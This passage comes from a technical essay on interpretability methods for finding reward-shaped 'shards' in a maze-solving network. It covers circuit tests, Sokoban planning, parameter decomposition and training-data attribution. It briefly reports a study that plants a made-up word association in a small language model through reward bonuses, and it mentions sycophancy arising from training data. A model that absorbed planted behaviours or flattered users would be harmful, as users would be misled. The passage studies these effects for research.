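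This simple product can count an effect twice. With the cheese near, it gives $g$ and $c$ a contribution of 2 each, although together they raise the log-odds by only 2. CODEC's standard version uses Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as the activations move from a starting point to their actual values. With a starting point of zero, it gives $g$ and $c$ a contribution of 1 each, for the correct total of 2.

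Melander and colleagues tested CODEC mainly on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, using 50,000 images. For the "black widow" class, removing the 2% of channels with the most weight in the two most relevant modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions were better at identifying the channels a class depended on than modes based on activations. Contributions are estimated from gradients, which can be close to zero when a unit's effect has reached its limit. The removal experiments are therefore stronger causal evidence than the contributions, although Melander and colleagues call a contribution a direct causal measure.

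CODEC's results also varied little between random starts. That is encouraging after the results from language models, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Melander and colleagues summed all the modes associated with a class before comparing runs, and individual modes could differ more. For language models, they have so far analysed only how the method's computing needs grow.

A researcher could apply CODEC to the maze network by taking as the output the log-odds of the move toward the cheese over the move toward the corner. Using the probability of moving up instead would mostly find movement channels such as 121. The researcher would calculate the contributions at the decision squares of many mazes and look for a mode that is strong in the contexts where a cheese shard should be active. CODEC's modes use only positive contributions, so finding what pulls the mouse toward the corner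 would take a second run with the log-odds reversed. Removing the cheese mode's channels should make the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, whichever direction it lies in, and leave its route to the corner intact.

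## Evidence from circuits and components of the weights

A channel, a steering direction or a sparse feature is at most one part of a calculation. A circuit claim is a claim about the whole calculation, that a particular subset of a network's parts and connections turns the input into a certain behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, whereas a circuit account also has to show how parts in different layers affect one another. There is no such account for the cheese channels.

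### How researchers test a circuit

Researchers usually draw the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, such as channels, and each edge carries one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of the edges, and it should pass three tests:

- Faithfulness: with every other edge switched off, the circuit still produces the behaviour.
- Completeness: nothing relevant lies outside the circuit. The usual check is to switch off the circuit and see whether the rest of the network fails.
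- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing it could do without.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to GPT-2. In the main task, the model reads a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". With only one circuit of 1,158 edges, 3.6% of the total, the model got every example right. With only the other 96.4% of the edges, it was right 46% of the time, about as good as guessing.

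The result of a faithfulness test depends on what replaces the missing edges. Some methods use activations from another input, which can carry much of the original information, so the circuit may not be producing the behavior alone. Chen and colleagues mostly used zeros, which is stricter but can also mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested a small language model on questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling the selected neurons, which replaces their values with those from other capital questions, also had almost no effect. Their values hardly changed between questions, so they probably didn't carry the answer. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on. Channel 55 in the maze network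 passes this check because resampling it changes the mouse's moves.

The usual check for whether a circuit is complete is whether the rest of the network scores low without it. *Query Circuits* (2025) explains that a low score shows only that the rest can't do the task on its own. For example, Chen and colleagues found a second circuit, with 1,289 edges, that also got every example right and shared only 96 edges with the first. The edges outside the first circuit therefore include 93% of the second, yet together they score only 46%.

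Disrupting a few parts of a network may also severely impair a behaviour that takes far more parts to produce. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies circuits that handle the concept of animacy, and tests separately which parts are enough to produce the behaviour and which parts it depends on. The circuits that could reproduce the behaviour were often large, but disrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges in the full model nearly destroyed it in all four models tested.

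### What a shard claim adds

A researcher would also have to find a gate that opens in certain contexts, and trace the path from that gate to the action, before calling a circuit a shard. For the cheese shard, the gate would control how much the represented cheese position affects the action. Mini and colleagues didn't identify such a gate or trace its path to the action, and neither did the two later studies of the network described above.

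The standard tests need adapting because a shard is only one of several influences. In the toy mouse example, the log-odds of choosing the cheese are $2g-1$. If a researcher zeroes everything except the cheese part, the log-odds near the cheese, where $g=1$, rise from 1 to 2, and the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The part therefore fails the faithfulness test even though it is exactly the cheese influence. The circuit should instead reproduce the difference that the cheese makes to the log-odds. The researcher also has to test near and distant cheese separately, because an average over all mazes would hide the gate.

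### Planning in Sokoban agents

The most complete account of goal pursuit inside a reinforcement learner probably comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent that Bush and colleagues probed runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations to the next move, so it has a memory, unlike the mouse.

Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan square by square and tracked how it developed. The plan seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent revised routes that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan predicted its later behaviour better.

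They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the move they wanted. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

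| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between directions, so some of these levels are easy to disrupt. The researchers also had only 25 designs of each type, which they rotated and reflected to make 200 levels. Still, the gap is large, and an edit counted only if the agent finished the puzzle, so damage to the network can't explain the successes.

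Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a similar network builds its plan. They found that they could read the plan from single channels without a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, is high on a square if a box will move right from there. The network works roughly as follows:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path next to them.
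2. Other filters extend each piece, one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
3. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.
4. Channels for the agent's own movement copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box.
5. Four channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and four more spread it over the whole board, where the final layers read it.

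Several interventions support this account. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of paths. Erasing what those channels carried over from the previous move lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to try to make the agent take a different move, which worked 99.7% of the time in the last group of channels and 86.3% of the time in the box channels. Cutting the connections behind step 3 left two competing routes active at once. With the weights of the extension filters multiplied by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

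The account has gaps, such as 21 channels that nobody could label, but the same extension filters appeared in four other training runs. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies Bush and colleagues' method to other Sokoban networks. In that study, a two-layer network started with a less complete plan than a deeper one but caught up within a few moves.

This is much better evidence for the second criterion than anything from the maze network, because it traces the influence of the targets through to the action. Bush and colleagues also found that the plan became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra computation time. That suggests training produced the plan, but it doesn't show which rewards were responsible.

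The first criterion is harder to assess. The network has gates, but the ones Taufeeque and colleagues describe are local. If one box has to go right through a square and another later has to go down through it, the "right" channel blocks the short-term "down" channel until the first push is over. This gate controls when the agent carries out a step, not whether it pursues the goal. Sokoban rewards the agent only for getting boxes onto targets, so there is no context in which that pursuit should switch off. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, a plan formed even on boards without an agent, so boxes and targets may be enough to trigger it. To look for a gate on the goal itself, researchers would need an agent with a second source of reward that sometimes conflicts with the first.

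Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. It searches for the same outcome in every level, so it resembles the single-goal agent that shard theory's advocates argue against, but the search consists of simple local rules, and the agent's preferences reflect them. It tends to keep going straight, and it prefers short routes only because they usually connect to a target sooner. When the researchers started it off with a 13-step route and a 7-step route that each needed two more squares, it took the longer one. This fits Turner's picture of intelligence built from interlocking heuristics, although here the heuristics serve one goal.

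### One big circuit

Looking for a shard's circuit assumes that the network has separable parts. Beren Millidge questioned this in his 2022 essay *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*. He took shards to be loosely coupled subnetworks and contrasted this with a "one-big-circuit" view, in which the whole network is tightly coupled and each reward modifies all of it, slightly changing the probability of every action. He also described an intermediate possibility, in which separate parts interpret the situation and a shared system then chooses and carries out an action.

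Millidge thought the evidence was mixed. In the image classifier InceptionV1, features in one layer depend on many features in the layer below, which is evidence for one big circuit. But in language models, researchers had isolated circuits for particular tasks. He knew of almost no studies of the relevant case, reasonably large networks trained with policy gradients.

Evidence from networks studied since then partly supports each side. Near the maze network's output, the same channels push the mouse toward both the cheese and the corner, which is closer to Millidge's intermediate possibility than to two separate subnetworks. The Sokoban network's path channels constantly affect one another, so it would be hard to remove one part of the plan. But both results concern particular layers or a single goal, and neither rules out a separate gate for each goal in an agent with several goals.

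A related argument is that shards shape a network through gradient descent, and nothing in gradient descent pushes their imprints into one place, in either the weights or the activations. Researchers can force the imprints into one place, for example with gradient routing, which confines chosen updates to chosen parts of the network. But if the imprints are spread out, searching for the cheese shard channel by channel would fail even though the shard exists.

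The reply is that "one place" depends on how we describe the weights. Suppose a network has just two weights and has learned two computations, one with strength $a$ that adds its two inputs and one with strength $b$ that subtracts the second from the first:

$$(w_1, w_2) = a\,(1, 1) + b\,(1, -1)$$

Both weights depend on both computations, so neither weight belongs to just one of them. But $a$ and $b$ are still separate, and anyone who knew the two directions could set $b$ to zero without affecting $a$. Neurons, channels and layers are units of the architecture, and the algorithm a network has learned may have different units. A spread-out shard could therefore still be separable, but separating it requires finding the right directions.

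### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that search for those directions. It began with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced. The later versions write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes along one direction in its output, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. Training the decomposition keeps three things small: the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights, the number of pieces the network needs for each input, and the change in the output when the unneeded pieces are removed.

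In the toy network from the first section, the score for moving right is a cheese weight times a cheese input plus a corner weight times a corner input. Suppose these weights are $(2, 1)$. When only the cheese is to the right, the split into $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ needs one piece. The split into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ also adds up to the original weights but needs both pieces for that input, so the method selects the first split. However, if the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction in every training maze, the single piece $(2, 1)$ is enough for every input, so the method, like a sparse autoencoder, needs mazes with the cheese in other places.

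The versions differ mainly in how they decide that a component is unneeded. APD estimates each component's importance from gradients and runs the network again with only the most important ones, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains. The newer method, SPD, learns to predict which components each input needs and tests the prediction by removing random amounts of the others. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also describes L3D, which reconstructs the gradients for individual examples rather than the network's weights.

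*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial method called VPD, which searches for the removals that do the most damage. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the log-odds of an action and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so someone who tested only that removal could conclude that neither is needed, but removing either one alone changes the log-odds by 5. When there are thousands of pieces, random removals might miss a harmful combination such as removing one of these two and keeping the other.

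In toy networks with known mechanisms, these methods have recovered mechanisms that were spread across neurons or layers, overlapped in superposition, or needed several dimensions. By 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues had scaled the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Only a small fraction of the pieces mattered for any one input, and many of the pieces in the attention layers spanned several attention heads, the units into which the architecture divides those layers. As a proof of concept, the team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

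These methods are useful for finding shards because they list which pieces each input needs, which comes close to measuring the first criterion directly. The list also makes the one-big-circuit view testable, because if that view were right, no decomposition would leave most of the pieces unneeded. The result from the 67-million-parameter model counts against the view for that model, but that model was trained on text, without rewards. The maze network has about one-nineteenth as many weights, so its size shouldn't prevent the same test.

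The methods assume that a network's mechanisms add together in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that this assumption approximately holds in the networks it studies and leaves open whether it holds in other networks. If the assumption fails for the maze network, a poor decomposition would not show that the network has no shards.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit in a network may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each one as a series of logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each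 to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained the network on several tasks at once, but adding tasks beyond four did not lower it further.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in parts that do very little, since Méloux and colleagues didn't require circuits to be minimal. But they report that choosing the sparsest circuit would still have left more than one explanation.

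Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 by penalizing each new search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. In nine tests, they found pairs of accurate circuits in which the shared edges made up only 4% to 11% of all the edges in either circuit. They conclude that the model has no unique mechanism for these tasks.

Chen and colleagues' data seem less one-sided than that. Their two circuits for the "Mary and John" task share 96 edges despite the penalty, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. They nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits they found for the task. Those eleven alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and three of them did so 86.7% of the time. When the researchers banned these three edges, their search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it did find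 good circuits when they split the task by the order of the names. Whether a behaviour has an indispensable core therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines the behaviour. "Seeking cheese" might have a core even if "seeking cheese on the left" and "seeking cheese on the right" can each do without it.

The three edges also show how removal tests can fail. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the edges one at a time would have thought that none of them mattered. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) advises checking any insight from a circuit on the full model, because the search may have left out backup components.

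Yavuz examined how often separate groups of neurons can each change a model's answer. The models answered two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing 12 neurons with their values from the first step often made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each riddle. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but it makes sense, since almost any change to the network can reverse a weak preference. At decision squares where the mouse is nearly indifferent, many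 unrelated parts of the network could change its choice without being part of a cheese shard.

If many subsets of a network can reproduce a behaviour, finding one of them is weak evidence that the network contains a shard, even though a shard's circuit doesn't have to be unique. A control would be to run the same search on the maze network that trained with the cheese always in the corner and learned to ignore the cheese. If the search found a cheese-seeking circuit there too, that would show it can find circuits for behaviour the network could produce but doesn't.

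Non-uniqueness matters more for locating and counting shards. Turner's definition depends on how many shards there are, but two alternative cheese circuits that switch on in the same contexts and favour the same outcome shouldn't count as two shards. A researcher would therefore do better to group circuits by gate and outcome than to count them.

Méloux and colleagues note that people who mainly want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Someone who wants to stop the mouse from seeking cheese could use any circuit that lets them do it. But if the network has several such circuits, removing one might not change the mouse's behavior, as GPT-2 kept answering correctly after losing any one of the three edges.

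## Evidence from tracing a trained network back to its rewards

Even a complete description of the circuit for seeking cheese would not settle the third criterion, because it would explain how the mouse seeks cheese but not which rewards produced the circuit. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the network with different rewards. Data attribution is an alternative for a network that is already trained. It uses saved copies of the network and a record of its training to estimate how much each event contributed to a later behaviour.

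### From one event to a later behaviour

First we need a number $f(\theta)$ that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the move toward the cheese in a particular maze. Multiplying each entry of its gradient by the change that an event made to that weight, and adding up the results, gives the event's approximate effect on the behaviour. With the policy-gradient update, this is

$$I(e,f) = \alpha\,\hat{A}_e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_e \mid s_e)\cdot \nabla_\theta f(\theta)$$

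where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $s_e$, $a_e$ and $\hat{A}_e$ are the situation, action and advantage in event $e$. A positive score means that the event strengthened the behaviour. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced this method, called TracIn, for networks that learn from labelled examples.

The toy network from the first section has one weight for cheese to the right and one for the corner to the right. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose the network moves right in two events. In event A, the cheese and the corner are both to the right, and the advantage is 2. In event B, only the cheese is to the right, and the advantage is 1.

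Multiplying each event's gradient by its advantage gives $(1, 1)$ for A and $(0.5, 0)$ for B. The gradient of the log-probability of moving right is $(0.5, 0)$ when only the cheese is there and $(0, 0.5)$ when only the corner is there. The scores are therefore:

| Event | Effect on moving right for cheese alone | Effect on moving right for the corner alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × (1 × 0.5) = 0.05 | 0.1 × (1 × 0.5) = 0.05 |
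| B | 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 | 0 |

Event A strengthens cheese-seeking more than event B does, but it strengthens corner-seeking by the same amount. Only event B strengthens cheese-seeking more than corner-seeking. So someone looking for the origin of a cheese shard should compare each event's effects on both behaviours, rather than pick the events with the highest score for one. The approximation is good here because the step is small. The actual increase in log-probability for cheese alone from event A is 0.049.

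Storing the weights after every update is usually impractical, so researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals. They calculate the score at each checkpoint $\theta_i$ and add up the results:

$$I_{\text{CP}}(e,f) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat{A}_e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_e \mid s_e)\cdot \nabla_\theta f(\theta_i)$$

Suppose the toy network has a second checkpoint late in training, when its weights are $(2, 1)$. It already moves right 95% of the time in event A's situation and 88% of the time for cheese alone, so both gradients are small. Event A scores only 0.001 at this checkpoint, which brings its total to 0.051. Garima and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that recognises handwritten digits, where one checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to the step-by-step ones than the final checkpoint did.

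This sum is designed for training that visits every example once between checkpoints, but a reinforcement learner like the mouse uses an event in one batch and then discards it. For the maze network, a researcher should therefore use the checkpoint closest to the event's batch. A score at any other checkpoint estimates the effect the event would have had at that time, not the effect it had.

### What reinforcement learning adds

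A network normally learns from a batch of events at once. The formula can divide the batch's effect among its events because the batch's gradient is the average of theirs. But the formula only approximates the change in behaviour, and there is no obvious way to divide the actual change. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the ideal version of TracIn assumes plain gradient descent with one example per update, which is unrealistic. In the maze network's training, each event was also used in three passes over its batch, and PPO's limit on the probability ratio could cancel its effect in some of them.

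The advantage estimate makes it harder to trace an update to a particular reward. If the critic predicts a reward of 6 before a move and 7 after it, the simplest estimate gives the move an advantage of about 1, although no reward has arrived yet. The critic learned to make these predictions from rewards in earlier episodes. By scoring the move, we can learn that this event strengthened the behaviour, but not which earlier rewards caused the critic to raise its prediction.

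Each update also changes which events happen next. If an update makes the mouse more likely to turn right, the mouse visits different squares and gets different rewards. Deleting one event therefore means replacing all the training that followed it, and the new training would probably contain other events that had much the same effect. Garima and colleagues note that deleting one of several copies of an example may have no effect even when the copies together matter a great deal. The maze network trained on 100,000 mazes, so nearly every event must have had close copies. It makes more sense to ask about groups of events, such as all the moves made when the cheese and the corner lay in different directions.

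### Attribution within one round of training

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, adapted TracIn to online reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects its own data as it learns. They describe their study as the first on this problem. Because the data change as the agent learns, they analyse one round at a time. In each round, the agent collects a batch of records with its current policy, and PPO then updates the policy on that fixed batch. They score each record by its effect on either one action in one situation or the agent's overall reward.

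The tests covered six tasks, including small navigation worlds and a driving simulator. The records that most reduced overall reward had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, some of these records rewarded moves away from the goal or penalized moves toward it. A reinforcement event can therefore strengthen a computation that did not help produce reward.

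In the driving simulator, the records that taught the agent to slow down when close behind another car changed during training. At first, the highest scores went to any record in which the agent slowed down with a positive advantage or did something else with a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic. Later, the highest-scoring records came from situations similar to the target. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and noisy.

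The middle phase closely resembles the "similar" reinforcement events in Pope and Turner's definition of a shard. The method partly guarantees this, because situations that produce similar activations tend to produce similar gradients and therefore high scores. But the pattern was absent at first, so it isn't purely an artefact of the formula. Early updates seem to have strengthened a general tendency to slow down, which later came to depend on context.

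Hu and colleagues also removed records with negative scores during training. Their agents then matched the standard ones in 20–67% fewer rounds, whereas removing records at random made learning worse. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar filter to language models. This is good evidence that the scores can identify records that hinder learning, but weaker evidence that they can identify the cause of a particular behaviour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't be clearly interpreted as measuring what would have happened without a record.

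### Following an event's effect into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, start from that counterfactual. They ask how a later behaviour would change if one sample dropped out of one update and training then continued, with the altered policy collecting its own data. Retraining for every sample would take too long, so they estimate how the difference in weights, $\Delta$, passes through the later updates:

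$$\Delta_j = A_j\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

The first term describes how update $j$ enlarges or shrinks the existing difference. The second describes the effect of collecting different data. $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the difference in weights at the start of the round. If each later update shrinks the difference by 10%, only 12% of it remains after 20 updates, a loss that a score from a single round can't detect.

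In a simulated spacecraft landing task, some samples that looked harmful in the short term helped later. Single-round scores also tended to overestimate the long-term value of samples from late in an episode. This could be a problem for the maze network, because the last few moves before the cheese best distinguish cheese-seeking from corner-seeking. A single-round method might exaggerate how much those moves contributed to a cheese shard.

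Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining. For two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they chose 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times without each subset. In FrozenLake, they removed single samples. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
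| New method, ignoring changes in the data collected | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| New method, complete | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The new method does better, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation may be noise in the retraining results. The FrozenLake figures are also uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.16 for the first two methods. These tests covered only two rounds, and errors could build up over a run as long as the maze network's. Allowing for changes in the data made no difference for the robots, though Liu and colleagues say this need not hold everywhere.

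### A behaviour with a known cause

Attribution is easier to judge when someone has planted the behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model. Training on ten text examples first taught the model to link one made-up word to another. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the responses that contained the second word received a bonus. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the bonus responses and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses did not change it, so the bonus responses were a cause of the behaviour.

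The gradient methods seemed to find the bonus responses, which made up about 40% of the responses they selected, compared with 9% by chance. But a ranking by the size of each step's gradient, which did not take the behaviour into account, did at least as well in two of the three runs. This is because GRPO, the training algorithm, compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic. If all of them get the same reward, they contribute nothing to the update. The bonus made the rewards differ and so produced gradients. A large gradient therefore showed that the model had learned something in that step, without identifying what.

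Within the steps that changed the model, no method did noticeably better than chance. That was almost inevitable, because this analysis stored only one gradient per step and could not separate the responses within it. When Nautiyal calculated a gradient for each response, the results varied between runs and even between samples from the same model. The model's fluency was also at least as good as the gradients at predicting which responses contained the planted word.

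In all three runs, the gradient for the planted word alone pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient for producing that word in real responses, with a cosine similarity between 0.11 and 0.30. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole responses. For the maze network, this would mean scoring individual moves rather than whole episodes.

This is a single-author preprint about one planted word in a small model, and its per-response analysis used newly generated responses instead of the originals. Its main control still applies directly to the maze network. A move whose outcome the critic predicted badly tends to have a large gradient regardless of what the mouse learned from it, so attribution scores should beat a ranking by gradient size alone.

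A planted cause is also easier to find than most natural ones. Nautiyal cites research in which sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, came from examples spread throughout the training data, so filtering them out meant removing much of the data. Cheese-seeking probably also came from many training episodes, since every rewarded episode ended at the cheese.

### Comparing saved checkpoints

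Checkpoints show when an influence appeared, which narrows the set of events that could have produced it. For the maze network, a researcher could take a fixed set of mazes and measure at each checkpoint how much the cheese changes the log-odds of moving toward it. If the change is near 0 at one checkpoint and 1 at the next, the cheese's influence grew between them.

The same measurement can also check the attribution. As Garima and colleagues show, the exact effects of all the updates must add up to the total change in behaviour. So if the measure rose by 1 and the scores of all the events during that interval add up to 0.9, the scores are at least plausible. If they add up to 0.1, the approximation has failed, or something else caused most of the change. For single steps of the digit network, estimated and actual changes correlated at 0.978, but longer intervals allow more error. *Understanding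 AI from the Inside* also warns that using only selected checkpoints can make the scores less accurate.

The choice of checkpoints matters because a network learns different things at different times. Garima and colleagues looked for mislabelled pictures in an image classifier's training data. Deer and frogs stood out at the 30th checkpoint and trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned those classes at different stages. A mouse might likewise learn to go up and to the right long before it learns to respond to cheese.

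Shard theory suggests that, between two such checkpoints, the events that most increased cheese-seeking relative to corner-seeking should be moves for which the cheese and the corner lay in different directions, like event B in the toy example. If a researcher found that the other moves contributed just as much, that would be evidence against the first section's explanation for the two goals.

Attribution could also help separate the effects of policy and critic training on the layers they share. The training objective adds a term for each, so the gradient divides exactly into two parts. Scoring these parts separately would estimate how much of the cheese's influence on the mouse's moves came directly from learning to predict reward. The estimate could miss indirect effects, because critic training could create a feature early on that policy training later connects to the moves.

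If nobody saved the original checkpoints, a researcher could repeat the training, but the new network might develop differently. In Nautiyal's three runs with identical settings, the final models produced the planted word in 100%, 40% and 70% of the tests.

### Clustering the weight updates

All these methods need the researcher to choose a behaviour first. Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* clusters the updates instead, since there are standard ways to measure how similar two updates are. An update could belong to several clusters at once, so Drori proposes training a sparse autoencoder on updates instead of activations. Each decoder vector is a direction in weight space, which Drori calls a shard, and the corresponding cluster contains every update in which that vector's feature is active. Drori admits that the definitions are somewhat arbitrary and says the aim was to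 produce something people could quickly implement.

Let $u_t$ be the update at step $t$, $z_{tk}$ the strength of feature $k$ in that update, and $d_k$ the feature's direction. Leaving out the autoencoder's constant term, the total change in the weights is

$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = \sum_t u_t \approx \sum_k \Big(\sum_t z_{tk}\Big) d_k$$

A researcher could therefore test a candidate shard by subtracting one feature's total contribution from the finished network and checking whether the mouse stops seeking cheese but still finds its way to the corner. This test is needed because the clustering is evidence only about the third criterion. A feature that is active in certain updates need not correspond to a computation that is active in certain mazes, or to one that affects behaviour at all.

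The maze network's updates might also be too mixed to cluster usefully, because each one averages over moves from many mazes. If every batch contains about the same mixture, the effects of different kinds of event vary together, and the autoencoder can't separate them. Clustering the gradients of individual moves would avoid this. The usual autoencoder also can't give a feature a negative activation, so it would need one feature for strengthening cheese-seeking and another for weakening it.

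Drori lists three practical obstacles:

- The updates take up a lot of memory. For a language model with 8 billion weights, 10,000 updates at two bytes per weight would need 160 terabytes. Drori suggests using only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning and keeping only the latest updates.
- The autoencoder itself would be huge. With 1,000 features, it would need about 16 trillion weights for the same model. L3D, one of the parameter decomposition methods, reduces the number by building the encoder and decoder from simpler pieces.
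- It may be impossible to rebuild an update accurately from a small number of features, such as 100.

The first two obstacles are much smaller for the maze network, which has 3.5 million weights. Storing 10,000 updates at four bytes per weight would take 140 gigabytes, and an autoencoder with 1,000 features would have about 7 billion weights, which is large but feasible.

No published work appears to have tried the proposal. The closest may be *SAEPO* (2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder in the reinforcement learning of language models. But it trains the autoencoder on activations beforehand, keeps it fixed, and uses its features to assign credit to individual tokens.

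### Whether rewards change only a few weights

Drori hopes the third obstacle won't arise, partly because of a result by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*). They compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96.0% of the weights had not changed. Fine-tuning on example texts left only 6–15% unchanged. In two cases they repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same model.

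Later work has challenged the interpretation. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a fixed threshold is unreliable for models stored in bfloat16, a number format whose precision depends on the size of the number. With a threshold relative to each weight's size, they found 36–92% of weights unchanged across a set of mostly newer models. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

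Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain how rounding produces the effect. At each step, about 99% of the weights have a nonzero gradient. But a weight stored in bfloat16 changes only if the update is at least roughly 1/256 of its value. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008, while a typical update at their learning rate is about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the stored value. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one run, only 0.54% of the weights in this copy stayed the same after an update.

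So reinforcement learning seems to leave many of the stored weights unchanged, but this doesn't mean that the rewards acted on only a few weights. Rounding doesn't explain everything, either. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms, and the visible changes tended to occur in the same places. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that had changed in either of two models had changed in both, compared with roughly 43% by chance.

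Where the weights changed depends partly on the starting model, which makes it harder to identify the responsible rewards from the location of the changes. The direction of the change may be more informative. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different models trained by reinforcement learning don't share update directions. But these differences may be random, so they are not yet evidence that the directions reflect which rewards a model received.

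Even an update that changes a small share of the weights could involve many features. Five percent of 8 billion weights is still 400 million numbers, and 100 features could reproduce the changes only if those numbers changed in coordinated patterns. Conversely, a single feature could account for an update that changes every weight. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes had nearly the highest possible rank, so they can't be written exactly as the sum of a few simple pieces. This could be a problem for L3D's shortcut, although they measured the total change over training, and individual updates may be simpler.

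All these results come from language models that had learned most of their abilities before the first reward. The maze network started from random weights and learned the whole task through reinforcement learning, so most of its weights probably changed.

### Persona vectors

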